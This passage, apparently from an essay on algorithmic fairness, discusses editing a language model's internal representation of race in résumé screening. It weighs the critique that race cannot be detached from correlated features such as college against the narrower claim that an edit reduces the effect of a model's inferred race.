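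An edit to a real network may remove more than the engineer chose to remove. Karvonen and Marks took their directions from scenarios that resemble matched applications, yet the edit also removed most of the gap between colleges. They counted this gap as bias, so they were content to lose it. Someone who wanted the model to keep giving credit for a particular college would need to check whether the edit had removed that too.

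### A detachable trait or a narrower question

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the mistake of treating race as a separable trait is common beyond causal diagrams, including in talk of proxies, statistical adjustments for features that correlate with race, and most interpretations of audit studies. A critic could say that internal edits make the same mistake. The edit divides an activation into a part for race and a remainder, and the engineer treats the remainder as neutral information about qualifications. But the model learned the associations of colleges, neighbourhoods and job titles from text written in a society where race affects all of these. On this view, removing one direction leaves much of race's meaning in the remainder.

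The critic could also question whether the midpoint is neutral, as Karvonen and Marks describe it. The midpoint is a number halfway between two averages, and it is unclear what race, if any, the model attributes to the applicant at that value.

A defender can grant all of this and say that the edit addresses a narrower question, which is whether this model would have made the same decision about this résumé if it had inferred a different race. Anyone with access to the weights can investigate that by running the model again with the edit. The model's inference about race has to be separable enough from its other computations, which experiments can check, but race itself doesn't have to be separable from the rest of society. Karvonen and Marks make a similarly limited claim. They want to reduce the influence of race and gender on decisions such as whom to interview, and they accept that an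 edited model might still associate nurses with caregiving.

This defence seems right, but it only supports saying that an edit reduced the effect of the race a model inferred, if tests on new cues confirm this, and not that the edit removed race from the decision. After the edit based on matched applications, an applicant from group 0 still scores a point less than one from group 1 with the same experience. She could accept that the model no longer responds to her group and still object that it gives a point for attending a college she was kept out of because of her group.
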